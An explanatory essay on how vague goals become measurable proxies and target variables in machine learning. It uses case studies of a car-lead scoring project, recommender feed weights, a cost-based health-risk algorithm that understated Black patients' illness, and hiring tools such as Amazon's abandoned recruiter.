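# Turning vague human goals into objectives a machine can optimise

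## From a vague goal to a number a machine can maximise

Objective specification means turning something people want into a quantity that a computer can calculate and maximise. Organisations need it whenever they hand part of a decision to software. An employer wants good staff, and a video site wants to show people things they will be glad to have watched, but neither goal is a formula. Software can only learn to predict quantities that somebody has recorded, and can only maximise a number that somebody has defined. Somebody therefore has to choose what to predict and define the number to maximise, and much of what people wanted can be lost in the process.

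The vocabulary comes mainly from statistics and the social sciences. The *goal* is what people want, stated informally. It usually involves a *construct*, an idea such as intelligence or social class that people can't observe directly and must infer from measurements. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The *target variable* is the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict, and the *objective* is the formula whose value the system is built to maximise.

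People start with a goal and name the construct, or abstract quality, that it depends on. They choose a target variable as a measurable stand-in for that construct and collect past examples of it. A model learns from the examples to predict the target in new cases, and a person or another piece of software uses the prediction to make a decision. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff but cannot measure how personable an applicant is, so settles for predicted sales figures.

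Even people with technical training conflate the early steps. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise in which 37 students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning class, worked in groups to describe a social problem as a prediction task. In the group that chose organ transplants, some wrote that the task was to decide who should receive an organ, and others that it was to predict who would receive one at a given hospital. Hospital records show who received an organ but not whether the hospital chose well, so a model that learns from them will tend to repeat the hospital's choices, good or bad.

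### How "better leads" became a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas found that translating a vague goal into a measurable one was messier than in textbook accounts, where managers and analysts agree on the problem at the start of a project. One of the two worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, taking notes and interviewing staff. The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

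CarCorp's project manager wanted data science to "improve the quality" of the leads, because dealers who got poor leads would stop paying for them. But the staff disagreed about what quality was, with some looking at a person's salary and others at whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. Everyone could accept that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality became "financeability", the likelihood that the person could get finance for a car.

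Financeability then turned out to depend on the dealer, because dealers had different approval rules. The team redefined the problem again, so that a good lead for a dealer was one that dealer would finance. The task was now to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the financing, and the target variable was the dealer's decision.

CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, since they had little to gain by doing so. Without those decisions, a matching model had nothing to learn from. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting them, and meanwhile everyone looked for existing data that might work instead.

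Credit scores looked promising because dealers rely on them. But American law bars CarCorp from getting exact scores without consent, and people have no reason to give it to a firm that makes no lending decisions. CarCorp had approximate score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and adding them had improved its predictions of financeability, so the new task was to predict the range for the other leads.

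Even the ranges needed work, because different suppliers divided them at different points. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. The business analysts proposed a simpler split into two classes, below 500 and above it, because market analysis and some trade wisdom suggested that approval became much more likely above that score. The wish for better leads had become a question of whether a person's credit score was above or below 500.

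It didn't work. The 476–525 bracket straddled the dividing line, where mistakes mattered most, and models that tried to separate the people in it did at best slightly better than chance. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but decided against it because they could not tell whether the data would help without buying it first. The project stopped two months later. When one business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, mistaking the last version of the problem for the one the project had set out to solve.

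Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies": credit range stood in for the dealer's decision, the dealer's decision for financeability, and financeability for quality. Each substitution was reasonable given the one before it, but together they affected which applicants dealers would see. Under the matching version, nearly every applicant would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the cut-off, an applicant below 500 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed such people in the past. But a matching model would reproduce whatever prejudices the dealers already had, while a cut-off might put unfamiliar applicants in front of them. Passi and Barocas do not judge which version was better, and CarCorp's staff never openly debated the ethics of the choice. The researchers inferred these consequences for a system that never worked, and they studied a single case in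 detail, though they report similar dynamics in other projects at the same company.

### Checking the stand-in

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a method for telling good proxies from bad ones from the social sciences, which have long measured things that can't be observed. One of the paper's simpler examples is socioeconomic status. If *s* is a person's true status, *i* is their true income and *î* is the income on file, then using *î* as a measure of status assumes both that *s* = *i* and that *i* = *î*.

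Either assumption can fail. An artist with a fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income alone indicates, so *s* = *i* is false. The other equation fails when income is measured wrongly. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured monthly income over a rolling one-month window. If a claimant received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could count £2,000 as a single month's pay and cut the benefit. If measurement errors are random and average out to zero, the average of many readings will approach the true value. But averaging can't correct the first kind of failure, because even accurate payslips don't include the artist's fortune.

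*Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the construct it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is a matter of degree, with seven aspects to weigh. Several of their examples come from "value-added" models, which score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

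| Aspect of validity | What to ask | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's leap from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
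| Discriminant | Does it track something else by accident? | A status score that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went into no part of the measure? | Height should give some indication of weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | People with lower status should tend to have worse health |
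| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | A cut-off at 500 could hide some borrowers from dealers |

Validity is a separate question from accuracy, mainly because a model can accurately predict labels that are wrong. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back during training, and if the labels on those examples are wrong in the same way as the training labels, the test won't reveal the error. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A model could predict those arrests perfectly and still miss crimes that led to no arrest, and it would count innocent people who were arrested as reoffenders. Researchers have since applied the framework beyond fairness research. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses it to examine language models that grade the output of other language models.

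### What data scientists settle for

This advice suits people who can design a measurement before collecting the data, but few people who build predictive models can do that. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen target variables in past projects. They also gave each of them a hypothetical project to reason through. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever materials are at hand. The word fits because the interviewees said they started from the data they had and worked out what it could stand for.

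They were trying to satisfy five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity (whether colleagues can understand the target and maintain the system), portability (whether the definition will carry over to another school or clinic) and the resources the target requires. These criteria conflict with each other, and when a candidate target failed one of them, the usual response was to change the target.

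Sometimes researchers swapped one outcome for another. One health-care researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome. It proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. Others found the switch controversial, understandably, since good predictions don't show much when the inputs are nearly the same thing as the outcome. The researcher accepted this weakness because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

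Combining was the other common move. An education researcher wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, for which no record exists. The solution was to predict each student's grades from their standardised test scores and look at what was left over:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

A student whose grades fell short of the prediction counted as having a poor work ethic. The researcher had some evidence for this measure, because the scores correlated with which students later stayed on and graduated. But the gap between predicted and actual grades also reflects everything else that separates grades from test scores, such as illness or a paid job. Combined targets can fail for social reasons too. Another interviewee built a measure of student "engagement" from several outcomes, found that engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever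 the results conflicted with their views, and went back to a single outcome they regarded as "hard data".

The interviewees also reused targets from earlier projects, refined definitions case by case, and trained models on an easily obtained substitute, which they checked against a better but scarcer measure. A data scientist at an online maths-tutoring platform used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a substitute measure of how well they could read, because only a small fraction of schools could supply test scores.

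Several interviewees had hard cut-offs for predictive performance. One used a threshold of 0.7 on a standard scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. They set no such minimum for validity, and relaxed it when the stakes seemed low or when a better measure would have cost too much. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance can be expressed as a single number and validity cannot. That seems right, and if so, teams will tend to favour performance even when validity should matter more. Still, a validity problem did end one project. An interviewee had a model that predicted coeliac test results with good accuracy, then realised that the only patients with test results were those who already looked ill to a doctor, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team found no way round this and dropped the project.

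The study included only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, so it can't show how often any of this happens. But these practitioners were already running rough versions of the social scientists' checks, mostly without the terminology. One pointed out that a twelve-hour stay in an emergency department may reflect staffing levels and have little to do with how sick the patient is, which is a reasonable concern about discriminant validity.

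### Scoring a post

Each system so far has had one target, but recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a social feed or on a video site, typically have many. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), several of whom work on such systems at large companies, describe a common design in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The system removes posts that break the rules, narrows the remaining pool (potentially billions of items) to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and gives each candidate a score. The highest-scoring candidates go into the feed, often after a step that adds variety.

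The score is usually some version of a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, such as liking it or commenting on it. Each *w* is a weight that the designers choose. Real systems add other signals, such as the source's credibility.

Suppose Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, and Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment.

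| | Like and comment both weigh 1 | Like weighs 1, comment weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 |
| Shown first | A | B |

Both columns show the same user and the same predictions. The order flips once a comment counts for more than three likes. Engineers can check the predictions against what users later do, but they cannot determine from records of behaviour whether a comment is worth two likes or ten. A company can test which weights raise some further measure, but it must still choose that measure.

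The social network X, formerly Twitter, works this way. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), X released code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, and the scoring favours likely positive actions and counts likely blocks against a post. X says in the accompanying description that a neural network predicts engagement probabilities for each post and that the final score is a weighted combination of them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post by someone who used AI to help examine a later version of the code, counts about sixty predictions per post. It puts the weight of a like at 0.5, a reply at 5 and a report at minus 234.

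Those figures come from one outside reader. The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not the running count of likes, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as readers of the code concluded. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. With these weights, a one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report subtracts about 0.02.

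The weights also change. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, examined the ranking code the company first published, when it was still called Twitter. Taking one file at face value, it counted a reply as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet. That makes a reply worth 54 likes, compared with ten in the later reading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms adjust such weights frequently, and that Twitter had already changed its file once since releasing it.

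The behaviours in these formulas, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares, are together called *engagement*. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else, so the correlation is an assumption that may not hold.

### Why the goal is hard to write down

Some of this comes from haste or tight budgets, but informal goals are hard to define even when people take their time.

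Words like "good", "fair" and "safe" are hard to turn into a number because people dispute what they mean, and the meaning shifts with the setting. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that it has several defensible and sometimes conflicting interpretations. They argue that many technical disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values. More data will not resolve such disputes. Platforms face the same problem with hate speech, because people constantly debate its definition and every version has side effects that somebody objects to.

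People also leave out conditions they don't think to mention. Even a person's height comes with some. Hair and shoes don't normally count, but they may matter to someone designing a workspace, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may be the useful figure. Leaving open points that matter to the person giving an instruction is called *underspecification*. A human assistant fills in most of these points without noticing, but a formula contains only what its designers put there. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues built a tool that scored essays from one to six, and tuned it to the accuracy measure most prominent in the research literature. The model that did best on that measure almost never gave a six. Nobody had specified that top marks should be attainable, and some students would rewrite an essay thirty or more times trying to get them.

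The people affected also want different things. CarCorp wanted dealers to keep paying, dealers wanted customers they could finance, and applicants wanted a car, but nobody defined lead quality from the applicants' point of view. Recommender systems have to satisfy users, producers, owners and bystanders, and values such as free expression and safety can conflict. One person's wants and needs can conflict too. Stray and colleagues ask whether a system that detects a likely eating disorder should keep supplying the dieting videos the user asks for. Choosing a ranking formula settles such questions, even if nobody has discussed them.

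Often the thing that matters has not been recorded. CarCorp had no record of the dealers' decisions, and its analyst thought there were "literally thousands of reasons" for bad credit that no dataset would capture. Platforms can ask only a few users, and only occasionally, whether a post was worth their time, whereas records of behaviour are larger by many orders of magnitude. Survey answers also depend on wording and are skewed by people's wish to look good. Collecting better records can also burden the people they describe. The data scientist at the maths-tutoring platform had too few test scores but did not want more tests, because they would take time out of the pupils' school day.

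### When a good measure becomes a target

Even if a team finds a measure that follows the goal closely, relying on it can make it less accurate. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. For example, a school test that carries no consequences may give a fair picture of what pupils know. Once the scores decide which pupils move up, teachers start teaching to the test, and the same score becomes weaker evidence of what pupils know.

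Several distinct mechanisms go by this name, and they can affect software as well as teachers. All of them cause problems for anyone who validates a proxy only once, before launch, using data from when nobody was trying to raise it. Stray and colleagues advise designers to identify the gaps between a metric and the underlying value, and to keep monitoring them as long as the metric is in use.

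## Patients who need extra care: predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health needs extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses in coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on software to pick out the patients who would gain most. By industry estimates, they apply such risk-prediction tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

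It is hard to work out who would gain most, because that means comparing how each patient would do with the programme and without it. Health systems avoid the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But nobody can observe need directly either, so the vendor predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. As at CarCorp, one proxy depended on another, because cost was a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit.

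Cost was a reasonable choice for several reasons. Sicker people generally receive more care, so cost and need are highly correlated. Insurance claims already record every patient's costs, whereas health has no single precise measure. The programmes also exist partly to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills might offer the largest savings. This vendor was not unusual either. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

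### The same score, but sicker

Obermeyer and colleagues could see the tool's inputs, scores and target variable and link them to patients' medical records, which outside researchers can rarely do. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

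The researchers measured overall health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than white patients with the same score. Their diabetes was more severe, for example, and the researchers calculated from earlier studies that a gap of this size implies a 30% difference in death rates.

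The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital enrolled patients this way, so the 46.5% is an estimate of the disparity, not the result of a change in practice.

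### Right about cost, wrong about need

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed all this. One such check is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whatever group they belong to. If *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome, a calibrated score satisfies

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

where E means the average and the bar means "given". When *Y* is cost, the equation roughly holds. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. When *Y* is the number of chronic illnesses, it fails.

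Both results are possible because the same amount of illness led to less spending on Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses.

An invented example shows why predicting cost more accurately can't help. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in one group and $1,600 in another. A patient with four conditions in the first group costs $8,000, and so does a patient with five in the second. A perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score. More data would only bring both predictions closer to $8,000, because an error in the same direction for a whole group doesn't average out. Removing race from the inputs doesn't help either, because the disparity is in the target.

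Overall averages would also have concealed the problem, because Black patients in the sample were sicker to begin with and so cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which may mean that many of them were treated late.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments because of transport, work or child care. They also point to discrimination and mistrust of the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributed.

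### Three targets from the same records

Obermeyer and colleagues next tested how much the choice of target mattered. They trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome belonged to the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

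| Model's target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total cost. The chronic conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, but it captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total cost model. According to the evidence the researchers cite, these programmes mainly prevent medical crises, increase spending on services such as primary care, and don't reduce costs overall. A hospital that wanted to prevent crises would therefore have lost very little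 by switching from total cost to chronic conditions.

It would have done even better with avoidable cost, which is arguably the closest of the three targets to what the programme does. But the model trained on avoidable cost selected fewer Black patients than the one trained on chronic conditions. The experiment shows that the choice of target has large consequences, but it can't show which target is right.

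Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they seem to have corrected little, if any, of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The researchers calculated that random selection within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. They credit doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. These simulations leave out many administrative and human factors that affect enrolment, so they are only a rough guide to what doctors could have achieved.

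### The vendor changes the target

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the vendor, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

To correct the bias, the researchers and the vendor then changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. They kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix this sort of bias by changing the target, without special statistical techniques for fairness.

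This is an impressive result for a change to one part of the system, but it calls for caution. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the health part of the new index predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also measured success by counting these conditions, so the correction was partly judged on what it was built to predict. The 84% also comes from a test on existing data. The researchers and the vendor hoped to include an improved version in a future round of development, but the paper does not report one in use or any effect on patients' health.

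### Predicting A while hoping for B

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue generally that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. In the title, A is the recorded quantity, such as cost, and B is what people care about, such as need.

If a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces, a tester with labelled photographs can count the mistakes. The vendor's hospital tool passed that kind of test, and finding its problem required a separate measure of patients' need.

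A poor proxy does this sort of harm when its errors differ between groups. If cost understated everyone's need by the same proportion, the patients would stay in the same order and the programme would select the same people. Obermeyer and colleagues see the same risk in other fields. Policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups, and hiring algorithms may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

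A target can be unfair even when the records are accurate. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model, never deployed, that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. The plan was to assign case managers to patients with short predicted stays, to get more patients through the hospital. The model learned that people from less affluent zip codes tended to stay longer, so the plan would have made them less likely to get a case manager. The records of past stays were presumably accurate, but a short stay is a poor guide to who needs help.

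### Illness that nobody has diagnosed

Chronic conditions look like a much better target than cost, but they can also understate illness in patients who have trouble getting care, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, even though they were sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still rank some of them too low. But they had more emergency visits and hospital stays, where doctors also make diagnoses, so the size of this effect is hard to guess.

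There is evidence that use of care can distort medical predictions in this way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were statistically significant predictors. They identify people who use a lot of health care, but none of them is relevant to predicting a stroke.

The study's findings on blood sugar and anaemia strengthen its case considerably, because laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do, although someone still has to order the tests. A simple count of conditions also has a construct validity problem, because it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

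The original assumption was that extra nursing helps the sickest patients most. This may be wrong, and even a perfect measure of illness would not test it. To find out, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning places at random.

Researchers have also looked for remedies that don't depend on finding a better target. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses statistical models of how proxies mismeasure the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care-management case and examines the choice of inputs, which matters because some inputs, perhaps including distance to the nearest clinic, could improve a prediction of cost without revealing anything about illness. Either approach needs outside knowledge of how the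 proxy goes wrong, since cost records alone can't show which patients went without care.

### What followed

In 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes the request and discusses the cost-based tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, alongside a formula for estimating kidney function. The kidney formula included an adjustment implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. That formula used race as an input but the cost-based tool did not, so a regulator who only looked for race among the inputs would miss the cost-based tool.

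The bias checklist, which its developers piloted on models of hospital readmission, includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The problem is also taught in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT economics lecture slides in which Autor (2025) uses the prediction of medical need to show what goes wrong and how to fix it.

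Practical help for developers has been slower to arrive. In 2023, Black and colleagues surveyed research on fairness in machine learning and found that most of it concerned statistical modelling and that researchers had neglected the earlier step of formulating the problem. Two years later, Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed specifically to help data scientists construct a target variable. The other toolkits they reviewed are mostly used after someone has chosen the target variable.

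## The best candidates: what hiring systems predict

An employer who wants software to find "the best candidates" must first decide what makes one candidate better than another. Employers mostly use such software to choose whom to interview, and rarely to make the final decision. The definition of "best" still matters, because applicants who aren't interviewed won't be hired.

Suppose a company has three applicants for a sales job. For each, it estimates yearly sales in thousands of dollars, the chance of staying for two years, and the rating out of 5 that a manager would give.

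| Applicant | Forecast sales | Chance of staying two years | Manager's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 100 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| C | 90 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

Candidate A ranks first on sales, B on staying in the job and C on the manager's rating. These rankings would differ even if every forecast were perfect, so an employer can't decide whom to interview just by improving the predictions.

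The company could combine the measures, but it would still have to choose how. It might put them on a common scale by giving the top applicant on each measure a 1 and the bottom applicant a 0, with anyone else in between, and then take a weighted average.

| Applicant | Equal weights | Sales count double | Rating counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| B | **0.54** | 0.48 | 0.47 |
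| C | 0.50 | 0.38 | **0.63** |

Each set of weights ranks a different applicant first. As with the weights in a social feed, somebody has to decide what the company values.

### Who gains from each definition

The choice of definition can also favour some groups over others. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) sets out how software that learns from past data can discriminate without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates Barocas and Selbst's point about target variables with punctuality. Suppose an employer defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If poorer people live further from work, traffic and unreliable trains will make them late more often. Where people from immigrant families tend to be poorer, the definition will count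 against them, even if they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues.

Staying in the job, the measure that put B first, can have a similar effect. In 2015 Barocas and Selbst gave evidence to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the American agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Their statement, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, describes how a company, Evolv, predicted which employees would leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It chose not to use distance, which could stand in for race because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies went on using it.

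Barocas and Selbst told the commission that the definition of "good" is a matter of judgement, so employers should consider how each possible definition would affect different groups before building a system. Passi and Barocas add that some outcomes are harder to predict for one group than for another. An employer who picks such an outcome will make more mistakes about the group that is harder to predict, even if the outcome is fair and the records are accurate.

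*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) is a free online simulator that lets people try this for themselves. It uses real results from eleven cognitive tests, grouped into memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The user moves five sliders to set how much each trait matters in a good employee, then does it again with different settings. For each definition, the simulator calculates everyone's weighted score, labels 100 people drawn at random from the top 15% as "good" employees, and trains a model to find people like them.

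The user can compare the gender, age, education and nationality of the people the two models select. Gala and colleagues report that different definitions often produce major differences in who is selected. The simulator can't show which definition would find better workers, because it has no data on job performance. But it does show that a manager who treats the definition as a technical detail may be unknowingly deciding how many women the company will interview.

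### People like the ones we have

Many employers give examples of good employees instead of defining "good". According to Gala and colleagues, developers of hiring systems based on cognitive tests often ask the employer to name current employees it considers good. Those employees play the test games, and a model identifies applicants with similar results, so "good" comes to mean similar to the people managers already like.

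Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of learning from the past in this way. Dastin reported its history in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters article based on five anonymous sources. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began building software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. One source said people at the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire them.

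The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system did not score men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Dastin's account does not specify the target variable, but it suggests how such models can end up rewarding the wrong things. The models tracked about 50,000 terms and gave little weight to common technical skills, such as the ability to write particular programming languages. Most applicants presumably listed these skills, so they did little to distinguish one applicant from another. The models gave more weight to incidental features, including verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were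 more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the programs to ignore the particular terms it had found. The models might still separate men from women in other ways, because they relied on the same patterns in the same résumés. The hospital tool had the same problem, since leaving race out of the inputs did not fix its flawed target.

The tool was also bad at picking candidates, though people usually remember the project for its sexism. The sources said it often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and that its results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The sources said recruiters had never relied on the rankings alone.

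The problem dates back to at least the 1980s, when a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applications based on its staff's past decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the staff had done so. The program worked well as a predictor of what the staff would have decided.

### The applicants nobody interviewed

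An employer could try to avoid this by predicting how well people will do in the job, but it only knows how well people did if it hired them. Economists call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision about some people is the reason their outcomes are missing. The employer lacks records because it turned applicants away, whereas CarCorp lacked them because dealers had no reason to share them.

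Let *Y* be 1 if an applicant would succeed and 0 otherwise, and let *x* be the details on the résumé. The employer wants to know

E[*Y* | *x*]

for everyone who applies, but its records can only give it

E[*Y* | *x*, selected]

The two are equal only if, among people with the same details, those the employer selected were no better or worse than those it rejected. Suppose 50 theatre graduates apply and a recruiter interviews the five who seem most promising, for reasons that don't appear in the data. Those five do well. A model trained on their results will overestimate how well the other 45 would do. If the recruiter interviews no theatre graduates at all, the model has no direct data on how they perform, and the employer may never discover that some of them would have been excellent.

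*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common ways of handling the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Some developers predict the recruiter's decision, which exists for every applicant. Others record everyone the recruiters rejected as a failure. Both methods treat the recruiter's judgement as the truth about the applicant, so the software learns any mistakes in it. The alternative is to train only on people who got an interview, which keeps the recruiter's decision separate from the outcome but leaves far fewer examples.

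Li and colleagues took this last route with data from a large American company that was hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in the first two years of the data, only 296 had a job performance rating. These were too few to train an accurate model of performance, so the researchers defined quality as the chance that the company would hire the applicant after an interview.

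This is another proxy, with the same weakness as the examples Amazon and the medical school used. It measures whether applicants satisfy the company's own interviewers, who may be prejudiced, and accept the offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results show whether software can improve hiring by the company's own standards.

### A bonus for the unfamiliar

An ordinary hiring model selects for interview the applicants it predicts will do best, based on past data. If that data includes few successful applicants of some kind, the model may give that kind low scores and so never learn more about them. Li and colleagues treat this as a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) and trying others that might pay better (exploration).

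Their alternative model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + *α* × uncertainty bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose details differ from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. If the model used only one detail, such as years of experience, the bonus would be

|*x* − *x̄*| / √Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)²

where *x* is the applicant's value, *x̄* is the average, and the sum covers everyone in the training data. An applicant twice as far from the average gets twice the bonus. Four times as much data with the same spread would halve it. The full version does the same with many details at once and takes account of how they vary together.

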